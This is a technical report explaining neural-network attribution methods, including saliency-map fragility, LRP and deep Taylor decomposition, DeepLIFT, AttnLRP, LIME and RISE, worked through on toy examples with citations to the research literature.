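Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured how much the maps change when the image changes slightly. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly. As a baseline test, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The labels stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. But on average fewer than 300 of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000, whether the scores came from plain gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT.

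That is a large change, but far more of the 1,000 pixels remain than would by chance. An image of this size has about 50,000 pixels, so a random reshuffle would keep about 20 of the 1,000. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random noise mainly disturbed small areas and left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. A person who looks at which region lights up is therefore less likely to be misled than a program that relies on the exact ranking of pixels.

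People can also alter maps on purpose. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to images that produced almost any map they chose, while the network's output stayed nearly constant.

Both groups trace the problem to curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its map can't change. In a curved function, a small change to the input changes the gradient by roughly the matrix of second derivatives times the input change. Images make this worse because tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large one. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found steadier maps for CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller than ImageNet's.

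Dombrowski and colleagues explain geometrically how the gradient can change while the output stays the same. The inputs that produce a given output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks.

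The toy network has such a kink where x₁ equals x₂:

| Input | Cat logit | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.99) | 1.01 | 2 | −1 |
| (1, 1.01) | 1.01 | 0 | 1 |

The inputs differ by 0.02 and the logit is identical, but the most important input changes from x₁ to x₂.

Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on this effect for networks that use softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. Softplus is (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)), and a larger β makes it more like a ReLU. As long as the gradient doesn't get too close to zero, its direction can change by at most βC times the distance travelled along the surface, where C depends on the weights. This guarantees steady maps when β is small, but a particular map may still be steady when β is large.

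Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the fragility they found comes from the network. The map correctly measures sensitivity to tiny changes both before and after the noise is added, so "it's doing what it is supposed to do". In the toy network, a slight increase in x₂ lowers the cat logit at (1, 0.99) and raises it at (1, 1.01), as the gradient predicts. In a ReLU network, the gradient predicts the effect of a small change exactly until the change is large enough to switch a unit on or off, so it is the right measure for someone who wants to know about changes that small.

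*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) takes the defence further. It argues that many fragility tests count the network's own weakness against the attribution method, because the network may treat two images differently even when they look alike to a person. In one of its examples, the network misclassified about half of the copies with random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% with noise of up to 0.06. A method that gave all those copies the same map would not reflect these changes in the network's output. The paper therefore proposes comparing maps only between inputs that are close together and have similar logits. This is a fairer test, but plain gradients can still fail it, as the two toy inputs with identical logits show.

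### Smoothing the map or the network

Smoothing only the explanation can make gradients steadier without changing the network itself. Dombrowski and colleagues compute the map from a copy of the network that replaces every ReLU with a softplus with a small β, around 1. This largely restored the original maps for images they had altered. They proved that, for a network with one layer, this method gives the same result as SmoothGrad with a particular kind of bell-shaped noise. In deeper networks, the two methods produce similar-looking maps. The softplus method needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

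In both cases, the map describes a smoother model than the one that made the prediction. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) call the resulting distortion an "explanation gap" in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They note that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, so smoothing may remove some detail the network used. According to *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), noise in the input of a convolutional network also shifts the map's highlights to different positions, so a pixel-by-pixel average would smear a highlight that had only moved.

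The alternative is to train a smoother network. Adversarial training does this by searching for small changes to each training image that increase the network's error, then training the network to classify the changed images correctly. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary training with adversarial training, and with a third version that also blurs the activations in an early layer. These are their results for plain gradients on two sets of photographs:

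| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: concentration of the map | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: instability relative to output | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette: concentration of the map | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette: instability relative to output | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

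Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them steadier when the researchers added noise to the image. However, it also raised the last measure, the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the logits, for which lower is better. Part of the increase may arise because adversarial training makes the logits change less, which raises the ratio even if the map is no less steady. Blurring the activations undid most of the increase on ImageNette but almost none of it on CIFAR-10.

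The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss, since the adversarially trained network misclassified 29% of the ImageNette images, against 4% for the ordinary one. Because adversarial training changes the weights, its steadier maps can't explain a prediction that an existing network has made.

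## Relevance passed backwards: LRP, deep Taylor decomposition and DeepLIFT

Another family of methods changes the backward pass without changing the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the layer below that, and so on until the shares reach the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

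### The conservation rule

The share that reaches a unit is its relevance. The relevance of the output unit is the score we want to explain, usually a logit. Write Rⱼ for the relevance of unit j, and Rᵢ←ⱼ for the part of it that goes back to unit i in the layer below. LRP requires two things:

- Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ, so a unit passes back exactly what it received
- Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ, so a unit's relevance is the sum of everything passed back to it

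The total is then the same in every layer, and the scores of the inputs add up to the output.

Conservation doesn't determine how each unit divides its relevance. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees neither a unique result nor a meaningful one. Their counterexample divides a linear classifier's output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each input's term. Every input then gets the same sign as the output, including those that lowered it, yet the scores still sum to the output. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) adds two cruder examples, one that gives every pixel an equal share and one that gives everything to the first pixel. The meaning of an LRP score therefore depends almost entirely on the rule for dividing relevance.

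### The rules on one neuron

Let zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ be the activation of unit i times its weight to unit j, and let zⱼ be the total that unit j receives, including its bias. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

- Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

A neuron with inputs 1 and 2, weights 3 and −1, and no bias has contributions of 3 and −2, which sum to 1. If its relevance is 1, the basic rule gives the inputs scores of 3 and −2.

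Both scores are larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided, because the contributions partly cancel. The closer they come to cancelling completely, the larger the scores get. If the second weight is −1.49, the contributions are 3 and −2.98, which add up to 0.02, so a relevance of 1 is divided into scores of 150 and −149.

The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

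- Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 1, the nearly cancelling neuron passes back relevances of 2.94 and −2.92. These add up to 0.02, so ε has absorbed 98% of the neuron's relevance.

The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, which keeps the denominators away from zero without losing relevance. Let zⱼ⁺ be the sum of the positive contributions and zⱼ⁻ the sum of the negative ones:

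- Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

Many later papers put a minus sign before β and require α − β = 1 instead. With α = 1 and β = 0, negative contributions drop out altogether, which gives the positive-only rule, also called the z⁺-rule. For the original neuron, the rules give:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
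| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = β = ½ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Positive-only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The fourth row uses example values from Bach and colleagues. The second input gets a positive score there even though it lowers the neuron's total, so the signs are meaningful only if β is zero or negative.

Researchers often combine several LRP rules in one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* explained classifiers of tissue images using the epsilon rule with ε = 1 for the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers below it. Two maps labelled "LRP" may therefore come from different calculations.

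### The basic rule is gradient times input

Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that the basic LRP rule gives exactly gradient times input in a ReLU network. Bach and colleagues were therefore wrong, in this case, to write that LRP differs from partial derivatives. Ancona and colleagues extended the analysis to other activation functions.

The proof works backwards from the logit S to show that every unit's relevance is its activation times the slope of S with respect to that activation, Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂S/∂aⱼ.

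1. At the output, the activation is S and the slope is 1, so the relevance S fits the formula.
2. Suppose the formula holds for one layer. The basic rule then gives each unit in the layer below Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼ · ∂S/∂aⱼ.
3. For a ReLU, aⱼ / zⱼ is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. This is also the slope of the ReLU.
4. The expression is therefore aᵢ times the sum, over all units j, of the weight, the slope of the ReLU and ∂S/∂aⱼ. By the chain rule, that sum is ∂S/∂aᵢ, so the formula holds for the lower layer too.

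At the inputs, this gives xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. In the toy network at (2, 1), the entire cat logit of 3 passes back to h₁ and then splits into 4 and −1 at the inputs, the same scores as before.

The proof also shows that nearly cancelling contributions are less of a problem in ReLU networks than one would expect from the single-neuron example. A unit whose total is 0.02 has an activation of 0.02, and its relevance contains that activation as a factor, which cancels the small denominator. With other activation functions f, the ratio f(z)/z replaces the slope and can be very large. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 when its total is 0.01, so the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gave no meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid or softplus units, because the scores were concentrated on a few features.

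With biases, the equality still holds if zⱼ includes them, but relevance is no longer conserved. A bias takes the share bⱼ/zⱼ of its unit's relevance and passes none of it on. If the example neuron has a bias of 1, its total is 2. If its relevance is also 2, the inputs still receive 3 and −2, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1. If the bias is −0.5, the total and the relevance are both 0.5, but the inputs again receive 3 and −2, which sum to more than the neuron's relevance. In the toy network, the dog logit at (2, 1) is 1 and comes entirely from the bias, so both inputs score 0.

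Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the bias's share over the inputs if necessary. This restores the sum, but it credits the inputs with a constant that doesn't depend on their values.

So in a ReLU network, the basic rule has the same faults as gradient times input, including zero scores for saturated inputs. The alpha-beta and positive-only rules are different calculations and need their own justification.

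### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues tried to provide one with a Taylor expansion. They choose a root point x̃, an input at which the output f is zero, and approximate f(x) from there:

- f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Each term is the score of one input. In their illustration, x is a photograph of a building and x̃ is the same photograph with the building blurred out. The scores then show which of the changed pixels account for the output.

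Such a root is hard to find for a whole network, and the search may fail. The nearest root may also look identical to the original image, in which case a person cannot learn anything from the differences. Deep Taylor decomposition instead expands each neuron separately, because roots are easy to find for single neurons.

The example neuron outputs ReLU(3x₁ − x₂), which is 1 at (1, 2). Its output falls to zero on the line x₂ = 3x₁, and every point on that line is a root. The choice of root determines the rule:

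| How to reach the root | Root point | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink both inputs towards zero | (0, 0) | 3 | −2 | Basic |
| Take the shortest way | (0.7, 2.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | w² |
| Shrink only inputs with positive weights | (0.67, 2) | 1 | 0 | Positive-only |
| Move each input towards whichever end of its range, here 0 to 4, lowers the output | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 | zᴮ |

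The slopes stay at 3 and −1 between the input and each root, so all four expansions are exact and each pair of scores adds up to 1. Yet the score of x₂ ranges from −2 to 0.4, and its sign depends on the root. It is positive in the second and fourth rows because x₂ is higher at the root than at the input, and lowering x₂ raises the output.

Montavon and colleagues derive the last three rules from the values that a layer's inputs can take. If any value is possible, they use the nearest root, which leads to the w²-rule. Activations that come out of a ReLU can't be negative, which leads to the positive-only rule, and pixels have a minimum and a maximum, which leads to the zᴮ-rule. This improved on choosing α and β by trial and error. It also connects LRP to the older weight formulas, because the w²-rule divides relevance in proportion to squared weights, much as Garson's algorithm uses absolute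 weights. But the w²-rule multiplies the result by each neuron's relevance, so its scores differ from one input to the next.

The three derived rules never produce a negative score if the output is positive. This assumes that nothing in the image counts against the class. But Ancona and colleagues found that blanking out some pixels raised the class score. The derivation also requires biases of zero or less. For large image classifiers, Montavon and colleagues treated positive biases as extra neurons that can absorb relevance.

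They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, with a network that had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. Most of the relevance fell on the target digit, which is some evidence that the maps reflect what the network does. The scores were also positive and added up to the output, but both properties follow from the formulas and would hold even if the explanation were bad.

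### Roots that move with the input

The derivation is less secure in deeper networks, where a hidden neuron's relevance is its activation multiplied by a factor that depends on the layers above. Montavon and colleagues treat this factor as constant, arguing that it depends only weakly on the activation.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, examined what happens without that approximation. The method gives scores similar in form to gradient times input if the root points stay fixed when a layer's input changes slightly, but it can justify any explanation if they move with the input.

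We can see why with a single unit. Suppose its relevance is R(a) = a − ã(a), where a is its activation and ã is the root. To pass this relevance down another layer, we need the slope of R, which is 1 − ã′(a). At a = 3 with a root of 0, the relevance is 3. If the root stays at 0 as a changes, the slope is 1. If the root moves twice as fast as a, the slope is −1, although the relevance at a = 3 is still 3. The theory doesn't specify how the root should move, so the slope could be any number, and so could the scores in the layer below.

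The roots behind the standard rules move when the input changes. For the example neuron, raising x₂ from 2 to 2.1 moves the positive-only root from (0.67, 2) to (0.7, 2.1). The usual version of the method leaves this movement out of the calculation, so it gives a definite answer that no longer follows from Taylor's theorem.

A root must also lie in the same linear region as the input, meaning the connected set of points around the input that share its gradient. In a small network, Sixt and Landgraf found a substantial number of inputs whose roots lay outside this region. The toy network shows that a point that is neutral for one neuron need not be neutral for the whole network. For h₁ at (2, 1), the positive-only root is (0.5, 1), where h₁ is zero but h₂ has turned on and the cat logit is 1.

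These results remove a theoretical guarantee that Sixt and Landgraf found other researchers citing as a reason to trust LRP, but they don't prove that the maps are wrong. Separate experiments that randomise a network's later layers have produced more direct evidence against some of the rules.

### What "relevance" means

So far, we have defined relevance only as whatever the chosen rule passes back, so a user can't know what a score of 3 means. Bach and colleagues describe it as the "local contribution to the prediction function". Two later papers are more specific. According to *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), a feature is relevant if it is present in the input and the classifier reacts to it. A squared gradient measures only the classifier's reaction. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*,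 which uses LRP to study how individual people walk, describes relevance as a generalisation of the terms wᵢxᵢ in a linear model.

A linear model is a good test of these answers because each input's contribution is easy to see. For the function 3x₁ − x₂ at (1, 2), the terms are 3 and −2, and setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3. The basic rule gives the same scores as these terms. The positive-only rule gives 1 and 0, and the w²-rule gives 0.9 and 0.1, so neither generalises the linear case. The w²-rule also fails the other test, since a pixel with a value of 0 can receive most of a neuron's relevance if its weight is large.

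The proponents' answer therefore fits the basic rule best, and in ReLU networks that rule provides no information beyond gradient times input. The positive-only rule can still have a clear meaning at a single neuron, where it shows each input's share of the positive contributions. But it is misleading to read the score as the amount the output would fall without that input. In the example, x₁ has a score of 1, but removing it from the linear function lowers the output by 3.

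### DeepLIFT

The user never sees the root point that an input is compared with. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) makes the comparison explicit. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) set out its current form in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. The user chooses a reference input, equivalent to a baseline, and runs it through the network to find each unit's reference activation. DeepLIFT then explains the difference Δ between each activation and its reference value. Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-black image as the reference for handwritten digits, and either the expected frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence for DNA.

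The method uses multipliers. If Δx contributes C to Δy, the multiplier is m = C / Δx. This is like a slope taken over the whole distance from the reference instead of over a tiny step. Multipliers combine along paths the same way slopes do, so one backward pass is enough to compute them.

Two rules supply the individual multipliers:

- For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. The bias is the same for both inputs, so it cancels.
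- For a nonlinear function of one number, the multiplier is Δy / Δx. This is the Rescale rule.

If Δx is close to zero, the ordinary slope replaces the ratio. The contributions always add up to the difference between the output and the reference output, so the biases absorb no relevance.

This repairs saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network with two inputs:

- h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
- y = 1 − h

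At (1, 1), y is 1 and both slopes are 0. Removing either input alone leaves y at 1, because the other input is enough to keep it there. From the reference (0, 0) to (1, 1), the total inside the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and h goes from 1 to 0, so the Rescale multiplier is −1 / −2 = ½. Each input has a weight of −1 into h, and h has a weight of −1 into y, so each input gets (−1) · ½ · (−1) · 1 = ½, and the two contributions add up to the whole output.

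DeepLIFT also removes sudden jumps in the score. For a single ReLU with a bias of −10, gradient times input gives x a score of 0 at x = 9.99. At x = 10.01, the unit is on and the score is 10.01, although the output is only 0.01. DeepLIFT, with a reference of 0, gives 0.01.

Both examples depend on biases. Ancona and colleagues proved that with a zero reference and no biases, the Rescale rule gives the same scores as the epsilon rule with a negligible ε. In a ReLU network, these scores again equal gradient times input. So with a zero reference, the Rescale rule differs from gradient times input in a ReLU network only because of how it handles biases.

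Shrikumar and colleagues also suggest a correction for the earlier problem that adding the same function to every logit can change the contributions without changing any probability. They subtract from each input's contribution to a class its average contribution over all classes. In the toy network, x₁ and x₂ contribute 4 and −1 to the cat logit and nothing to the dog logit, so the corrected cat scores are 2 and −0.5. Adding 5x₂ to both logits changes the cat contributions to 4 and 4 and the dog contributions to 0 and 5, but the corrected cat scores are still 2 and −0.5.

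### When contributions cancel

The Rescale rule can still assign zero to an input that affects the output. The smaller of two positive numbers, min(x₁, x₂), can be computed as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (5, 3), the ReLU receives 2 and outputs 2, so its multiplier is 1. The input x₁ contributes 5 directly and −5 through the ReLU, for a total of 0, while x₂ contributes 3. The rule attributes the whole output to x₂, even though the output would be 0 if x₁ were 0. Gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients also assign zero to x₁.

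The RevealCancel rule treats the positive and negative contributions to a nonlinear function f separately. It measures the effect of adding the positive part twice, once before the negative part and once after it, and averages the two. It does the same for the negative part. With a reference total of 0, a positive part p and a negative part n:

- effect of p = ½[f(p) − f(0)] + ½[f(p + n) − f(n)]
- effect of n = ½[f(n) − f(0)] + ½[f(p + n) − f(p)]

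At (5, 3), p is 5 and n is −3. The effect of p is ½ · 5 + ½ · 2 = 3.5, and the effect of n is 0 + ½ · (2 − 5) = −1.5. The network subtracts the ReLU's output, so x₁ gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and x₂ gets −(−1.5) = 1.5, each half of the minimum.

The rule also changes the scores for the toy network at (2, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit, Rescale | 4 | −1 | 3 |
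| Cat logit, RevealCancel | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Dog logit, Rescale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog logit, RevealCancel | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The gradient of the dog logit was zero because h₂ was off. The Rescale rule also gives both inputs a score of zero for this logit, because h₂ is zero at the reference too. RevealCancel gives x₂ a positive score and x₁ a negative one. In this small network, its scores equal the Shapley values. In larger networks they only approximate them, because the rule averages over two groups at each unit rather than over all orders of the inputs.

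This sensitivity to cancelled contributions can be a drawback. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that if a unit fires only above some threshold, anything below it may be noise. The Rescale rule gives such noise a score of zero, but RevealCancel may give it a nonzero score because it considers the positive part on its own. The scores of −1 and 1 for the dog logit come from the same calculation, and they are informative only if the user cares about what kept h₂ off.

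In a test on handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues erased up to 157 pixels, 20% of the image, to try to make the network classify one digit as another. Erasing pixels chosen with RevealCancel shifted the network's scores towards the new digit more than erasing those chosen with the other backward methods, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in some layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients, which also handles saturation, did about as well as gradient times input, so saturation was probably rare in this network and the gain came from RevealCancel's treatment of cancellation.

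Shrikumar and colleagues found that DeepLIFT worked best on DNA when they combined its Rescale and RevealCancel rules. They generated sequences of 200 letters and inserted the patterns that two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind to. One of the network's tasks was to detect sequences containing both patterns. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes missed the TAL1 pattern. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer fixed this, and keeping Rescale in the convolutional layers reduced noise. They suggest that the convolutional layers act as pattern detectors, so the input to a detector that doesn't fire is mostly noise. This is a better test than judging maps by eye because the patterns were planted, but the choice of rule for each layer came from experience with this kind of network.

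### Transformers

The rules so far assume that each layer computes weighted sums and then applies a function to each sum. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also multiply activations by one another. In an attention layer, each token (a word or word fragment) receives a weighted average of information from other tokens. The network computes the weights from the tokens themselves, using a softmax.

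When a network multiplies two values, their relevance scores may not add up to the output. If y = uv, with u = 2 and v = 3, then y is 6. The slope is 3 for u and 2 for v, so gradient times input gives each factor 6, and the scores add up to 12. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a rule for products in 2016 that, with a zero reference, gives each factor 3, so the scores add up to 6. The version of DeepLIFT that Ancona and colleagues analysed had no such rule. They showed that it loses completeness on products, and that it failed to give meaningful results for recurrent networks with multiplicative gates.

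A linear approximation of the softmax around the current input can also leave part of the output in the constant term. With two attention scores of 1, the first weight is 0.5, and its slopes with respect to the two scores are 0.25 and −0.25. Gradient times input gives 0.25 and −0.25, which add up to 0. The entire 0.5 is therefore in the constant term, just as a bias can absorb all the relevance of a neuron.

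AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it to study errors by language models. They explain that LRP handles transformers with a separate rule for each kind of component, and that each rule treats its component as linear near the current input. AttnLRP gives up strict conservation between layers, which Bach and colleagues had made the defining condition of LRP. Tan and colleagues accept this because earlier tests had found AttnLRP's scores for input tokens more faithful than those of other methods.

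In practice, the calculation is again a modified form of gradient times input. The program replaces the slopes of certain components, runs one ordinary backward pass and multiplies the result by the activations. Tan and colleagues start from the difference between the logits of the wrong token that the model predicted and a correct alternative, so anything that raises both logits equally has no effect on the difference. The backward pass gives each input token one relevance value for every number in its internal representation, and they add these values to get a single score per token. Positive and negative values can cancel, so a token with a score near zero may still have affected the prediction.

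## Probing from outside: LIME and RISE

Unlike the backward methods, LIME and RISE only need to run the model. They hide parts of the input at random, record the output for each altered copy and use the results to work out which parts mattered. They hide many parts at once, whereas Zeiler and Fergus's grey square covered one region at a time.

### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, begin by dividing the input into parts that a person can understand. In a text, each part is a distinct word. In a photograph, it is a superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe what the standard program does with a photograph:

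1. Divide the image into superpixels, of which there were about 60 per photograph in their tests.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, keep or mask every superpixel with equal probability. Masking replaces the superpixel with its average colour.
3. Run the model on each copy and record the probability of the class.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger if the copy keeps more of the superpixels.
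5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probability from which superpixels are present. This model is the surrogate, and its coefficients are the scores.

Let z be an altered copy and z′ the list of ones and zeros that records which parts it keeps. If f is the model and g the surrogate, LIME looks for the g that minimises

- Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width. With a small σ, only the closest copies have much influence. Ω(g) penalises complicated surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite if g uses more than K parts, so an explanation contains at most K parts. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so they select them with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of the selected parts. The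 standard program for images skips this selection and only applies a mild penalty to large coefficients.

### What a LIME coefficient means

For the toy network at (2, 1), with zero standing for absence, there are only four possible copies:

| Inputs kept | Cat logit |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| x₁ only | 4 |
| x₂ only | 2 |
| Neither | 0 |

If σ is very large, all copies count equally. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, with enough copies, a part's coefficient is then the average output when LIME keeps the part minus the average output when LIME masks it. For x₁ this is 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, and for x₂ it is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. With two inputs these coefficients equal the Shapley values, but with more inputs they generally don't.

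The surrogate is 0.75 + 2.5z₁ + 0.5z₂, where z₁ is 1 if x₁ is present and 0 if it is not, and z₂ does the same for x₂. It predicts 3.75 for the original input, whose logit is 3, and is also off by 0.75 on each of the other three copies. No linear formula fits all four, because the effect of x₂ depends on whether x₁ is present.

The standard program gives the original a weight of 1, a copy with one of the two inputs missing 0.50, and the copy with both missing 0.0003. The surrogate can then fit the first three rows almost perfectly and ignore the last, so its coefficients become 1 and −1, the same as the removal scores from the start of the report. Changing the kernel width has reversed the sign of x₂'s coefficient, although the model and the input are the same. Both answers are correct, because removing x₂ raises the logit if x₁ is present and lowers it if x₁ is absent. The kernel width determines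 how much the second case counts.

For photographs, LIME's copies are usually not close to the original, despite the "local" in its name. With 60 superpixels, about 95% of the copies have between 23 and 37 of them masked. A copy with 23 masked gets a weight of about 0.69 and one with 37 about 0.31, so the nearer copy counts only about twice as much. Fewer than one copy in ten million has ten or fewer masked superpixels. The surrogate therefore describes how the model behaves on half-masked images. The 2016 paper describes a different scheme, which also draws the number of kept parts at random and so produces more copies close to the original.

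### How RISE works

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, objected that superpixels may not match the regions that matter to the model. RISE uses random masks that ignore what is in the image. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the procedure is:

1. Draw a 7-by-7 grid and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with smooth transitions between cells, so that the values now range from 0 to 1.
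3. Cut a 224-by-224 mask out of it at a random position, so that the cell boundaries fall in different places each time.
4. Multiply the image by the mask, which fades the hidden areas to zero, and record the model's score for the class.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and add up the masks, each multiplied by its score.

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, another image classifier. They did not mask each pixel separately because scattered changes to single pixels can sharply alter a network's output, and because there are 2 to the power of 50,176 possible pixel masks, compared with 2 to the power of 49 possible grids.

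The score of pixel λ is

- S(λ) = (1 / (E[M] · N)) · Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

Here I is the image, N is the number of masks, Mᵢ(λ) is the value of the i-th mask at pixel λ, E[M] is the average mask value (½), and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If the masks contained only ones and zeros, S(λ) would estimate the expected score given that the pixel is kept. With smooth masks, it is a weighted average of the scores, in which a masked copy counts more if the pixel is more visible.

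A pixel whose visibility doesn't affect the output therefore scores the average output over all masked copies, rather than zero. In the toy network, keeping or dropping each input independently gives RISE scores of 3.5 for x₁ and 2.5 for x₂. The average output over the four copies is 2.25, so an input with no effect on the output would score 2.25.

Subtracting 2.25 from the two scores and doubling the results gives 2.5 and 0.5, which are LIME's coefficients with a wide kernel. The same conversion works for any model if the masks are on or off with equal probability and independent of one another. LIME and RISE therefore measure much the same thing, and their maps differ mainly because they divide, fill and weight the image differently.

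RISE's maps are easy to misread because of the constant in its scores. Scores computed from probabilities are never negative, so a region that counts against the class scores below average. Suppose one map's scores range from 0.10 to 0.11 and another's from 0.10 to 0.60. If the program stretches its colours from the lowest score to the highest in each map, the two look equally vivid, though the first shows that no region matters much on its own. To tell them apart, a reader needs the colour scale and the average masked score.

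An irrelevant pixel next to an important one usually scores above average, because the same grid cell tends to hide or show both. The cells are 32 pixels wide, so the map can't show much finer detail.

### Interactions average out

Both methods produce one number per part, so they can't show how parts work together. Take a photograph with two relevant patches, both present, and three possible models:

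| The output is 1 if | LIME, wide kernel | RISE | Average masked score | Drop if one patch is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patches are present | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| At least one is present | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Exactly one is present | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Each number applies to either patch. LIME gives the same coefficients to a model that needs both patches and a model that needs only one. RISE's raw scores differ between these models, but both are 0.25 above the average, so the stretched heatmaps would look the same. In the third model, each patch raises the output half the time and lowers it half the time. LIME gives both patches a score of zero and RISE gives them the average, even though the output depends only on them.

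The second row also shows an advantage of hiding many parts at once. Removing either patch alone doesn't change the output, as in the saturated network from the discussion of DeepLIFT, but LIME still gives each patch half the credit.

### The size of the parts

A superpixel's score depends on where its edges lie. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a simple detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0. If the shape extends over p superpixels, each of them gets a coefficient of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ when the kernel is wide, because the other p − 1 must also be present for the detector to output 1. Five runs of LIME on a handwritten digit gave coefficients close to the values from this formula.

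Garreau and Mardaoui describe this as dividing the importance evenly, but the total also shrinks. Four superpixels get ⅛ each, for a total of ½, although removing any one of them would lower the output from 1 to 0. The score also halves when even a sliver of the shape crosses into a second superpixel.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how segmentation affects LIME. They set a network's weights by hand so that it counts the pixels of each colour and picks the most common one, which meant they knew which pixels it used. They scored each map from 0 to 1 against this correct answer, penalising both missed pixels and wrongly highlighted ones. LIME scored below their pass mark of 0.5 with one common segmentation program, between 0.5 and 0.6 with quickshift, the standard choice, and above 0.6 with Segment Anything, a large neural network for segmentation. The test images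 contain patches of uniform colour, which makes them unusually easy to segment. On real photographs, the correct answer isn't known, so it can't be used to choose a segmentation program.

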